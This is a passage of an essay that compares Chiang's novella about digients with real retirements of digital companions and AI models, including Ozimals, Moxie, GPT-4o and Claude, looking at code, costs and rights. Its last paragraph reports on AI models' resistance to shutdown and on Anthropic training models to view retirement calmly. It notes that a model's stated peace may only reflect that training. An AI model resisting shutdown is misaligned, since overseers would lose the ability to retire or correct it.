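The table puts the same five questions to the novella and to the real cases.

| Case | What failed | Who held the code | What survived | Who could pay | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroblast digients (novella) | The platform, Data Earth | The user group, once Blue Gamma's former owners released it | Every digient, and a private Data Earth | Binary Desire, but not the twenty owners | A port is under way, in return for rights to copies of Marco |
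| Ozimals, 2017 | The server that rabbits needed in order to eat | Eldritch ran it, and others claimed rights in it | Everlasting rabbits, and the others asleep | Eldritch couldn't afford a court case; supporters started a fundraiser | Pufflings stopped at once, and unprotected rabbits hibernated |
| Moxie, 2024–25 | The remote servers that ran its conversations | Embodied, which then released OpenMoxie | The robots, and a server program for owners to run | Embodied ran out of money | Owners who could set up a server had a way to keep their robots working |
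| GPT-4o, 2025–26 | Nothing; OpenAI withdrew it | OpenAI | Users' chats, and some access through the API for a time | OpenAI, and perhaps developers renting their own capacity | OpenAI removed it, restored it after protests and removed it again |
| Retired Claude models, 2026 | Nothing; Anthropic withdrew them | Anthropic | The weights, for at least the company's lifetime | Anthropic | Opus 3 stays open to subscribers; requests to the others fail |

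None of the real cases required a port. Second Life was still running when the rabbits fell asleep, the children's homes hadn't changed, and OpenAI's computers could still run GPT-4o. Chiang's owners have the code and the right to use it but can't afford the programming, while the real owners mostly lacked the code or the right to it. The novella makes the legal side look easier than it was for them. Ana's group gets a private copy of Data Earth and the source code of Neuroblast without any visible struggle, while Ozimals' customers couldn't get a server that confirmed their rabbits had been fed.

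Computing costs differ even more. In the novella, processing power is cheap, but the digients have little company. Many people wanted to talk to GPT-4o, but running it used expensive chips, even between conversations. If keeping an old model available cost $1 million a year (an invented figure), a hundred thousand subscribers could cover it for $10 each a year, but twenty would have to pay $50,000 each. A port has to be paid for only once per platform.

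Prices may fall far enough to change this. Anthropic mentions lower costs as a condition for reopening old models, and a model that needs a data centre today may run on a desktop computer in a decade. If so, keeping the weights is more useful than it seems, because users might get a stored model back years later.

In the novella, digients suffer most from a closure. Nobody has shown that any of these real systems has a mind, and there is little reason to suspect one in the rabbits, which were scripts attached to animated shapes. The known losses fell on people, including children, who had grown attached to something a company could switch off. Suspending these systems is therefore a milder act than suspending Jax, who understands what missing a month means and doesn't want to miss one.

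Anthropic is the only one of these companies to have asked its software about being retired. Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave generally neutral answers, and Opus 3 described itself as "at peace" with its retirement. Anthropic warns that such answers may reflect the context of the interview and how much the model trusts the company. It also says that it deals with models' resistance to shutdown partly by training them to regard it more positively, so a model's calm about retirement may only show that the training worked. In Chiang's story, Marco tells Derek that he likes the things he likes because Blue Gamma made him that way, but unlike the Claude models, he is not being interviewed by the company that made him.
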